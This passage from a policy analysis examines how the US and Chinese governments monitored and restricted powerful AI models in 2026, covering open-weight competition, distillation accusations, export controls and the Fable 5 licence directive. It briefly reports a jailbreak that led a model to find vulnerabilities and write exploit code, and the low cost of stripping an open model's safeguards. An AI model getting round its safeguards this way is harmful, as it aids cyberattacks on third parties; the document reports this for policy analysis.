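| US businesses may not use a model | Must switch | Must switch |
| Businesses must disclose which models they use | Keeps its model but may face criticism | Keeps its model but may face criticism |

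NTIA mostly had the first rule in mind. That rule would disturb existing users least, because nobody would have to rebuild anything on the day it took effect. This weakens the argument that growing use makes every restriction more expensive, since rebuilding costs come mainly from rules on hosting and use.

An old model does lose value, however. Epoch AI estimates that open models lag the best models by four months, so a company that could get no new open model for a year would end the year about sixteen months behind. This would be a serious problem for a company that sells a coding tool, since its customers could move to a rival with a newer model. A service that answers questions about cancelled bookings may be able to keep using the same model for a long time.

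People who rely on future open models increasingly depend on Chinese developers. Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla told Fortune (2026) that "the open frontier is becoming increasingly Chinese-built". American alternatives include Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam, but in July Axios described powerful ones as limited at best. A US rule against publishing cannot bind Moonshot or Alibaba. To keep a dangerous Chinese model out of American products, the government would have to restrict hosting or use, and these are the kinds of rules that force existing users to switch.

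A government could still write the rule narrowly. If officials restricted one new model within days of its release, few companies would have built anything on it, and those using its predecessor could carry on. The disruption would grow with each month of delay. Companies' reliance on a model is therefore a reason to restrict it quickly, but it is much less help in judging whether a government that has waited two years has waited too long.

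American users might also lose access to future Chinese models even if the US government does nothing. Uren noted reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models. If it imposed them, companies would face the same problem of finding a successor, and a US restriction would add little to it.

### Did the letters change policy?

The White House left open models out of its August framework for reviewing advanced AI, an apparent win for the industry. MacCarthy partly credits a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, and the timing fits, since staff presented the framework eleven days after the campaign's second letter. But officials had been rejecting restrictions long before either letter.

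In 2025, according to Axios, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, and circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Other officials considered a public warning about these laboratories. The White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four ideas, a year before the letters.

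Senior White House officials and cabinet members discussed Chinese models on the evening of 20 July 2026. Anonymous sources told Politico that the group did not seriously consider an outright ban, according to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*. If the sources were right, the officials had set the idea aside two days before the start-ups wrote their letter. On the day of the letter, Kratsios publicly supported open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of copying an American one.

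Uren, however, wrote on 24 July that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List. Reuters reported that by November officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies. If Uren was right about their intentions, officials changed their minds after the letters appeared, perhaps because of the letters or because they wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

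It is also unclear why the framework excludes open models. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it relies on developers volunteering. That may account for Chinese models, but Meta could submit an open model for review as easily as a closed one. The letters may have had more influence on the decision to exclude American open models. A draft from before 22 July that included those models would be good evidence of this, but the White House has not made even the final text public.

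Better evidence of the industry's influence came in November. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea would be adopted. If this account is accurate, officials were choosing among measures partly by how they expected companies to react, so the prospect of protest can affect policy even if no letter changes an official's mind.

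Widespread use also gives some politicians a reason to want restrictions. On 29 July, five days after the industry's letter, Senator Cotton (2026) wrote to Lutnick that he was concerned about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models. The Republican chairmen of two House committees opened an investigation and sent letters to Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. One of the chairmen, John Moolenaar, said no federal agency should use a Chinese model, because using one makes the government more dependent on such models. These critics see the companies' reliance on open models as the danger. They might well succeed in restricting some models, but a restriction imposed for that reason would not show that monitoring for misuse had worked.

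## Competition with China

If the United States barred its developers from publishing a dangerous class of open-weight model, Chinese developers could go on publishing theirs. Anyone who wanted such a model for an attack could download a Chinese one, so the restriction would prevent little harm. Ordinary users would move to Chinese models too. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* makes this argument, predicting that a halt to American open-weight releases would probably not slow China and would turn the rest of the world towards Chinese models. In the earlier calculation, the availability of Chinese models lowers e, the share of the damage that a restriction can still prevent, and the loss of users raises C, the cost of acting.

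The argument consists of three claims: that Chinese models would replace the restricted ones, that the United States would lose influence over technical standards, and that American open research would suffer. Any of them could be true without the others.

### Would Chinese models replace American ones?

A ban on publishing American weights would hold back American open models, so the relevant question is how long a Chinese developer would need to match those models. Most published estimates instead measure how far the best open models, which are largely Chinese, lag behind the best closed ones, which are American. Epoch AI puts that lag at about four months.

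Suppose criminals would use a new American open model to do 5 units of harm a month, and a Chinese developer would publish an equally capable model six months later. Banning the American model would prevent 30 units of harm, and more if software companies used those six months to fix the flaws that such a model could find. If an equally capable Chinese model were already available, the ban would prevent almost no harm.

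The second case was the usual one in 2026. The strongest open models in AISI's cyber tests were Chinese, first GLM-5.2 and then Kimi K3. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. The replacement claim is therefore strong for now, but it would fail if an American company were about to publish a model well ahead of the Chinese ones.

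American policy can also lengthen the lag. On 19 November, the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), this could delay the release of GLM-5.5, originally expected in November, into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power.

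These predictions come from anonymous sources, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, also expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term. If it does, a restriction on American weights might keep Chinese developers behind for longer in 2027 than it would have in 2026. How long a wider gap would last depends partly on Huawei, whose chips Chinese developers are adopting. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

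The replacement claim applies only to rules against publishing. A rule that required American hosts to remove every model above a certain level of danger would also cover Chinese models.

### Influence over standards

Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the year to August 2026, according to Just Security, which cautions that downloads do not translate directly into products or revenue. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements that attract more users. By March, people had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

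All this happened while American developers were free to publish, so a restriction would be responsible only for the additional users who moved to Chinese models because of it. Losing those users would matter only if they found it hard to leave and China gained power from their staying.

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares open models with telecoms equipment. Chinese state banks lent money to Huawei's customers on terms that other suppliers could not match. Huawei became the world's largest telecoms equipment company and held the most patents declared essential to the 5G standard. Its customers needed it for repairs and upgrades, and model users may similarly come to need the next release and the cloud services and chips that go with it.

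Sharma describes dependence on Chinese models as shallow so far. A government ministry that can retrain its system on an American model next quarter can still switch, and adapting a Chinese model to American chips takes days. Developers in Southeast Asia have mixed American and Chinese models to avoid relying on either country. But DeepSeek has begun designing models around the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day of its release. If users' software and skills become tied to that hardware, switching away from Chinese models will be harder.

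The predicted loss of influence depends heavily on how much the United States restricts. A ministry that wants a chatbot to answer questions about passports doesn't need a model that can write working cyberattacks. If the United States restricted only models with that ability, American developers could still compete for most of the world's users.

### American open research

The third claim holds only if American researchers depend on the American open models capable enough to be restricted. Some researchers already build on Chinese models. When the American company Thinking Machines Lab launched its open model Inkling in July 2026, it said it had based the architecture largely on DeepSeek-V3 and begun the later stages of training with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Asia Times reported.

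Inkling is only one model, but it suggests that research would continue after a ban on American releases and rely more on Chinese work. A ban on using Chinese models could do more immediate damage to American open research than a ban on releasing American ones.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues that open models slow progress by discouraging companies from investing in better ones. If he is right, a restriction might help American research overall, though more of it would happen inside companies that keep their models closed. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that customers who need the best model will still pay for it. He cites Linux, a free operating system that copied many functions of Windows and macOS and went on to support Android and much of the cloud-computing business.

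Congress has considered a bill to compete with China without restricting open models. The bill, which advanced in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).

### An approved blacklist

In June 2026, it emerged that the US had held off adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List, including DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that an interagency committee had approved the additions the year before, but the administration had not made them because it was wary of escalating tensions with Beijing. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) links the delay to a coming meeting between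 Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

This is good evidence that rivalry can stop a government from acting even when it has prepared to act. The administration had legal authority, a responsible committee and an approved list, which were most of what it needed. Preparation spares officials the work of drafting an order, but it does not reduce the harm a quarrel with Beijing would cause.

It is much weaker evidence about monitoring open models. The case against DeepSeek was that it had supported China's military and intelligence services, and CXMT was on the list although it makes memory chips. Nobody reported that the committee had found a dangerous capability in DeepSeek's weights.

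A listing might not have kept those weights from Americans. Stout points out that the Entity List restricts exports to the listed company and does not stop an American from downloading its published model. Hugging Face, for example, has used GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which is on the list. Axios, by contrast, described a listing as a move that would effectively cut off American access without a licence. A listing could still frighten American hosts into dropping a model. A direct ban on downloads would face a legal obstacle, because the main emergency-powers statute exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

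### Kimi K3 and the distillation dispute

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The company claimed that the 2.8-trillion-parameter model outperformed every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Quartz, 2026). Uren notes that independent rankings placed it third on one general index, second on another and first in a test of coding web pages. Later government tests found it far behind the leading American models, which shows how much the measured gap depends on the test.

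The US government responded mainly to how Moonshot had built the model. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction foreign models built by stealing from American companies. The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale and of using export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. According to Axios, Bessent then wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when distillation amounts to theft.

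Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that in April, before the accusation, a House committee advanced a bill to authorise sanctions for such copying, and a White House memo on the subject followed a day later. Even so, an official said talks about listing Moonshot were preliminary, according to Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, five days after Kratsios's accusation.

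Evidence that Moonshot copied American models would not by itself show that copying explains K3's performance. Anthropic had disclosed that Moonshot and two other Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it reported disrupting further attempts, and OpenAI linked part of a similar operation to people associated with Moonshot. Both companies compete with Moonshot, but they also have account records that outsiders cannot see. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

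There is more reason for doubt on the second question. Moonshot attributed K3's improvement to architectural changes and denied that distillation was responsible. Ball wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance, even though his employer is one of the companies complaining about distillation. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate distillation's effect.

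How much Chinese developers rely on distillation matters for the replacement claim. If they relied mainly on it, American companies could widen the gap by policing their own accounts. Chan thinks this would mostly affect updates to existing models, because distillation helps with the later stages of training. A new flagship model depends more on computing power, so the chip rule would probably affect it more.

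Even if Bessent had carried out his threat, the sanction would not have been a trigger in the sense used here, because officials would have imposed it for theft and not for what someone could do with K3's weights. A sanction for distillation could apply to a harmless model because it was trained on stolen outputs, and leave out a dangerous model whose developer had copied nobody.

### Disclosure, chips and investment

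By November officials were discussing the disclosure plan for companies that use Chinese models. It was much milder than a blacklist, and they hoped it would not anger industry or Beijing. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, welcomed the idea. The Hindustan Times reported that China's embassy objected to politicising technology. On 27 November, *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, still described the plan as under consideration.

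The shift from blacklisting to disclosure fits the idea that rivalry discourages action. Accounts of events in both June and November mentioned fear of Beijing's reaction. But within a week of the Reuters report, the administration took two steps bound to annoy Beijing. The new chip rule took effect on 19 November, and on 23 November Commerce moved to blacklist seven companies in Southeast Asia, including a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Alibaba denies that the unit ever diverted restricted chips, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*.

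Pressure to act on chips had grown after a scandal over alleged smuggling of Nvidia's products, so these steps may be weak evidence of the administration's general attitude to Beijing. They still show that it was willing to offend China for some purposes.

| Measure | Main reason given or reported | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies | National security, including DeepSeek's alleged military and intelligence work | Approved in 2025, with no listing of the group reported since June |
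| Sanctions or blacklisting for distillation | Theft of intellectual property | Threatened in July |
| Ban on American investment in Chinese AI developers | National security | Proposed in October |
| Disclosure of Chinese models in use | Reliance on Chinese technology | Under consideration |
| Licences for chips going to data centres that serve Chinese companies | Closing a way around existing chip controls | In force since 19 November |
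| Blacklisting seven companies in Southeast Asia | Risk of diverting chips to unauthorised users | Announced on 23 November |

None of these measures depends on a test of what an open-weight model can do. The chip rule has a numerical threshold, but it is for computing power, which officials can measure more easily than danger. According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the rule applies to data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of a standard measure of processing performance.

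Ambiguous evidence can also lead a government towards restriction, as it did with Treasury's proposal on investment. Treasury's current rules use thresholds for computing power and for how a company will use its AI, but it proposed to replace them with a flat ban because "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". NTIA had also struggled with thresholds, but under its policy that difficulty favours leaving models alone. Treasury used it to justify restricting everything, which was probably easier because the ban targets investment in a rival's companies.

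### A possible safety case

By autumn, officials also had evidence of danger. The chairmen of the two House committees wrote that in September an American AI developer had found Zhipu's newest open model about as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattack tools on its own. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier, and now anyone might be able to download a model with similar abilities.

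The chairmen also cited a government finding that Zhipu's model was the most capable open model yet released for cyber work, and they estimated that removing its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. They pointed to hacks of several of South Korea's largest banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model.

This may be the closest any open model came to crossing a cyber-risk threshold in 2026, but the evidence has gaps. The comparison with Mythos Preview came from an unnamed American developer that probably competes with Zhipu, and the government ranked the model only against other open ones. The bank attacks count as marginal risk only if the attacker could not have done as well with other tools. The chairmen wrote that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cyber skills. A five-month lag is worrying,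 but it falls within the four-to-seven-month range AISI had already reported in July.

The chairmen's recommendations would restrict the use of Chinese models but not their publication. They proposed banning the models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The cyber evidence strengthened their case, but the rules they wanted still depended on where a model came from, so they would cover even a weak Chinese model and leave out an equally dangerous American one.

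### Rivalry as a reason to restrict

The chairmen wanted to act sooner because of the experience with Huawei. A House committee warned about the company's equipment in 2012, but small and rural telephone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a programme of about $5 billion to remove Chinese equipment, which Sharma reports is still unfinished. This history supports the weaker claim that governments that monitor a risk act too late. It counts against the stronger claim that they never act, because Congress eventually did, and competition with China was a large part of the reason.

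Competition with China can also be a reason to restrict American open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the Biden administration's export rule exempted published weights, which left most open development outside a system meant to slow China. An official who wants to keep the best American technology from Chinese laboratories has a reason to restrict open releases even if no test has shown them to be dangerous.

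MacCarthy goes further, arguing that the United States could require any model sold there, open or closed, American or foreign, to comply with its safety rules. This would work only if Chinese developers valued American customers, and some evidence suggests they do. An executive at Z.ai said in 2025 that publishing weights was necessary to get people to use its models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, and the company's income from paying customers has reportedly tripled since K3's release. If American hosts had to reject models that failed a safety review, Moonshot could lose money even though people could still download the weights elsewhere.

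MacCarthy admits that American law cannot easily reach foreign data centres and customers. He proposes an agreement with China limited to shared dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The two countries already cooperate against child-abuse networks and online scam centres. Beijing also has reason to want limits, because a criminal with a capable model could attack a Chinese bank as easily as an American one. It has reportedly considered export controls on its developers' most advanced weights. If both governments held back the same class of model, neither would lose users to the other, and the replacement claim would no longer apply to the two countries that publish the strongest models.

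Such an agreement would be harder to verify than cooperation against scam centres, because each government would have to trust the other's tests or allow outsiders to repeat them. In MacCarthy's view, the United States has also weakened its position by leaving open models out of its August framework. Beijing has less reason to accept safety reviews as a condition of entering the American market when its developers can already enter without them.

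## Where governments did act in 2026

Two governments moved quickly against powerful AI models in 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide that evening. On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls that would cover the weights of the country's most powerful models. These two cases are the best available evidence of what allows a government to act. Neither refutes the strong claim that monitor-and-respond policies never lead to a restriction on open weights, because the American models were closed and the Chinese rule was still a draft in early December.

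### Three days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The government learned of the researchers' report, and Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on 12 June.

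According to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

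According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, the letter warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The letter did not give the facts behind this judgment. David Sacks gave a fuller account in public, summarised in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards, that could make a cyber weapon work. He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused.

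Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen the jailbreak find only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It later reported that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the open-weight developer Moonshot AI, had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what people could already do, and Fable 5 would have passed NTIA's test of marginal risk on this point.

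Anthropic had an interest in finding this, and the government has not published its own tests. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said the assessment was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). Four members of Congress had asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations in June (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability, the comparison NTIA would have wanted officials to make first.

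### Is using a model an export?

Commerce relied on two legal provisions. One, in a 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the Export Administration Regulations, lets Commerce tell a company privately, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that a particular export needs a licence because the item might reach a foreign military's intelligence service. These letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and Commerce had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler said that other departments had not reviewed this letter and did not need to.

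The legal difficulty is that Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's control; users only sent prompts and received answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. The provision on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, whereas the letter applied to all foreigners, including Canadians.

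The government might reply that giving access effectively hands over the technology, because rivals can distil the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive. Export rules let companies in the United States give foreigners the machine-readable version of a program, even though an expert can, with much work, recover the source code from it. Rozenshtein considers a different argument, that an answer explaining how to attack a computer network may itself be controlled technology. That could justify controls on some answers, but the letter restricted the whole of both models. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

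Rozenshtein calls model weights the cleanest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. But the regulations exempt software that has already spread widely, and the Biden administration's abandoned rule on weights did not cover the published weights of open-weight models.

An "is informed" letter to an American developer would probably have the strongest legal basis in the days before the developer published a model, and very little basis afterwards. Commerce has not tried this, as far as is publicly known. A developer who received such a letter could make a First Amendment argument that would be harder for Anthropic's customers to make, since publishing a file looks more like speech than running a paid service does.

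### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. It also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable to customers until 1 July, the day after Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put the interruption at 18 days.

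In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. The company says it blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because governments had no agreed standard for when to act. The scale's first criterion is how much more a jailbreak lets someone do than existing tools already allow, which is the same idea as marginal risk.

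All of this was possible because one American company controlled access to every copy. Commerce had to write only to that company, which had a great deal to lose by disobeying and could comply within hours. The company could then repair the safeguards and switch the models back on.

If Anthropic had instead published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the file would have had roughly 300,000 downloads in three days at gpt-oss-120b's rate. Fable 5 is probably much harder to run, so fewer people would have downloaded it, but the file would still have spread beyond anyone's control before a letter on 12 June. The new classifier would also have achieved little, because people running their own copies could leave it out.

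If Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, the directive was a mistake, but the government was able to correct it in 18 days. That supports the case for acting on weak evidence when the action is easy to undo. The damage to customers' trust may last longer. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the episode taught foreign governments and companies that American models can become unavailable overnight. It notes that Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the next day and marketed it as free of borders, and denies that this was a coincidence. Z.ai can't have built the model in a day, so the directive affected at most the timing and the advertising.

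The release matters more because GLM-5.2 later led the open models in AISI's cyber tests. Within a day of the US government restricting a closed model because of its cyber skills, anyone could download an open model with considerable cyber skills that no company could switch off. The United States did not restrict the open model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly complains that the wider debate concentrates on closed models while open ones narrow the gap.

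The government's motive is also in some doubt. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. But two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit its next release to approved users, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation, though it may have made the first step politically easier.

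### China's three thresholds

China's commerce and science ministries published their proposal as Announcement No. 48 on 16 October. Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or licenses. The proposal would add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. It would ban exports of 6 of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

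One entry covers the core technology of large models, including their weights, source code and architecture. It has three thresholds. The figures on which models cross them are as of late October and come from ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

| Threshold | What it measures | Chinese models that crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ computing operations | Work done in training | None released; the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
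| 2 trillion parameters | Size of the model | Four, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0 |
| "Global leading" capability, explained as a place in the world's top ten | Performance or use in public rankings | Unclear, because rankings disagree |

A model needs a licence if it crosses any one of the thresholds. Kimi K3 would need one because of its size, although no released Chinese model has used more than about a fifth of the computing work set as the first threshold. A model with 1.9 trillion parameters would fall below the first two thresholds but would still need a licence if it ranked among the top ten.

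The size threshold matters because Chinese developers are short of computing power. Many build models that use only a small part of their network for each task, so the models are large but take comparatively little computing to train. A rule based on computing alone would miss them. A developer could avoid the size threshold by keeping a model just under 2 trillion parameters, but the ranking threshold might still cover the model if it performed well.

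This partly solves a problem NTIA identified, that a small new model can outperform a large old one. But the draft does not specify whose rankings count, and it accepts rankings for overall performance, safety, training efficiency or number of uses. A model could therefore need a licence because many people use it, regardless of its capabilities.

None of the three thresholds measures danger. ChinaTalk reads the controls on large models as mainly a way to protect Chinese intellectual property, though it notes that Xi Jinping closely connects intellectual property with national security. Other entries in the draft address misuse, which is closer to the risks NTIA had in mind. They would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, and require licenses for some tools that find software vulnerabilities.

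### A duty to register

The proposal also created a registration duty that took effect the same day. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies must first register the export with the commerce ministry. This includes exports already begun but not completed. Registration is required when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registering is different from applying for a licence, since its purpose is to tell officials what is leaving the country.

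ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. China was therefore monitoring while it prepared to restrict. NTIA had recommended the same combination, but China had a draft rule and a legal duty to report from the first day. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

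*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. They had done so within six days of the announcement. So far, the duty seems to have required companies to register open releases without preventing them.

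### Does publishing weights count as an export?

The effect on open-weight models depends on a question the ministry has not clearly answered. Under the draft, using a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface would not count as an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that running a controlled model on servers abroad would count as one. The draft does not cover weights that are already public, so nobody would have to stop using Kimi K3.

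A developer that publishes new weights lets everyone abroad take a copy, even though it doesn't send them to a particular foreign customer. Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives authorising the use of model weights as an example of licensing technology abroad, and an open licence authorises anyone to use them. The ministry has also proposed an automatic licence for open-source releases. This suggests that the ministry regards publishing as an export, since otherwise no licence would be needed.

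However, the rule would not stop any publication if the licence really is automatic. A ministry spokesperson promised immediate clearance on filing, but Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what this would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Officials who can reject an incomplete filing or ask for more information can delay a release without refusing a licence. Colville also expects the new requirements to delay or prevent some deals between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies.

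The consultation ended on 15 November. Five days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described both the list of controlled technologies and the activities that need registration as unsettled. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) called the changes a proposal, so China had apparently not issued a final rule by then.

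Because the draft exempts public weights, a company with a large model nearly ready has a reason to publish it before the rule takes effect, though companies that want to stay on good terms with the ministry have a reason to hold back. In November, Ding and Anderson found signs that companies were holding back, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber skills of new models. The draft may not have caused all of this, since Alibaba may earn more from a closed flagship and Beijing was preparing separate safety standards at the time.

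### Why these cases and not open weights?

The table compares the two cases with that of the US government, which left open-weight models out of its August framework for testing advanced AI.

| | US directive to Anthropic | China's draft catalogue | US policy on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | One report of a jailbreak, whose importance Anthropic disputed | No published finding about a particular model; thresholds for computing, size and ranking | Official cyber tests, and disputed evidence of misuse |
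| Existing legal tool | "Is informed" letter, of doubtful use for remote access | Export catalogue and licensing system | Possibly the same letter before an American release; little after publication |
| Actors to reach | One American company | A small group of Chinese developers | American and Chinese developers, hosts, and everyone with a copy |
| Reversibility | Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days | Officials can change the draft or grant licences, but can't recall published weights | Officials could lift a restriction, but can't recall published weights |
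| Organised opposition | Anthropic, a customer's lawsuit and questions from Congress | No public campaign reported | More than 270 signatories to one industry letter, and a start-up association |
| Outcome by early December 2026 | Both models off, then restored with a new safeguard | Registration in force, no final rule reported | No restriction because of misuse |

The evidence does not explain the difference well. By the autumn, officials had test results and reports of attacks involving open models. These were at least as worrying as the jailbreak, since Anthropic said other models would do the same things without one. Commerce sent its letter in June even though the evidence was ambiguous, so ambiguity does not always prevent action. A government seems able to act despite considerable doubt when it can contact a specific party and reverse its decision later.

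Both governments also used laws and offices they already had. Commerce took a type of letter it had used for chips and applied it to a model, and China added entries to a 25-year-old catalogue. This is some evidence that having an instrument ready helps, but Commerce was only partly prepared. It had staff who could issue the letter, and it had the authority to do so or could plausibly claim it. But it had published no threshold for sending a letter and no conditions for withdrawing one, and the four members of Congress asked for both. Commerce could act in three days without publishing either, but Anthropic and other developers had to guess what would prompt the next letter.

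Legal preparation alone did not lead to action against foreign companies. S&P Global reported in July that the same Commerce bureau had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, though it had the power to do so throughout. The bureau did restrict an American company during that time.

The two cases in the table differ in almost every row, so any of these differences could explain the outcome, not just the number of actors. China's ministries also answer to a political system in which an industry campaign like the one in July would be hard to imagine. Two cases can't separate these causes, especially when one concerns closed models and the other is unfinished.

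A more telling case would be an American developer about to publish a model that government tests had found dangerous. Commerce would have only one company to write to, the weights would not yet have spread, and Commerce's legal argument would be at its strongest. If it still did nothing, the number of actors could not be the reason. Industry opposition or the government's wish to promote open models would be a much more likely explanation. Meta's plan to publish Muse Spark 1.2 came close to this situation, but no government test result for that model is public.

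## What monitoring achieves when nothing is triggered

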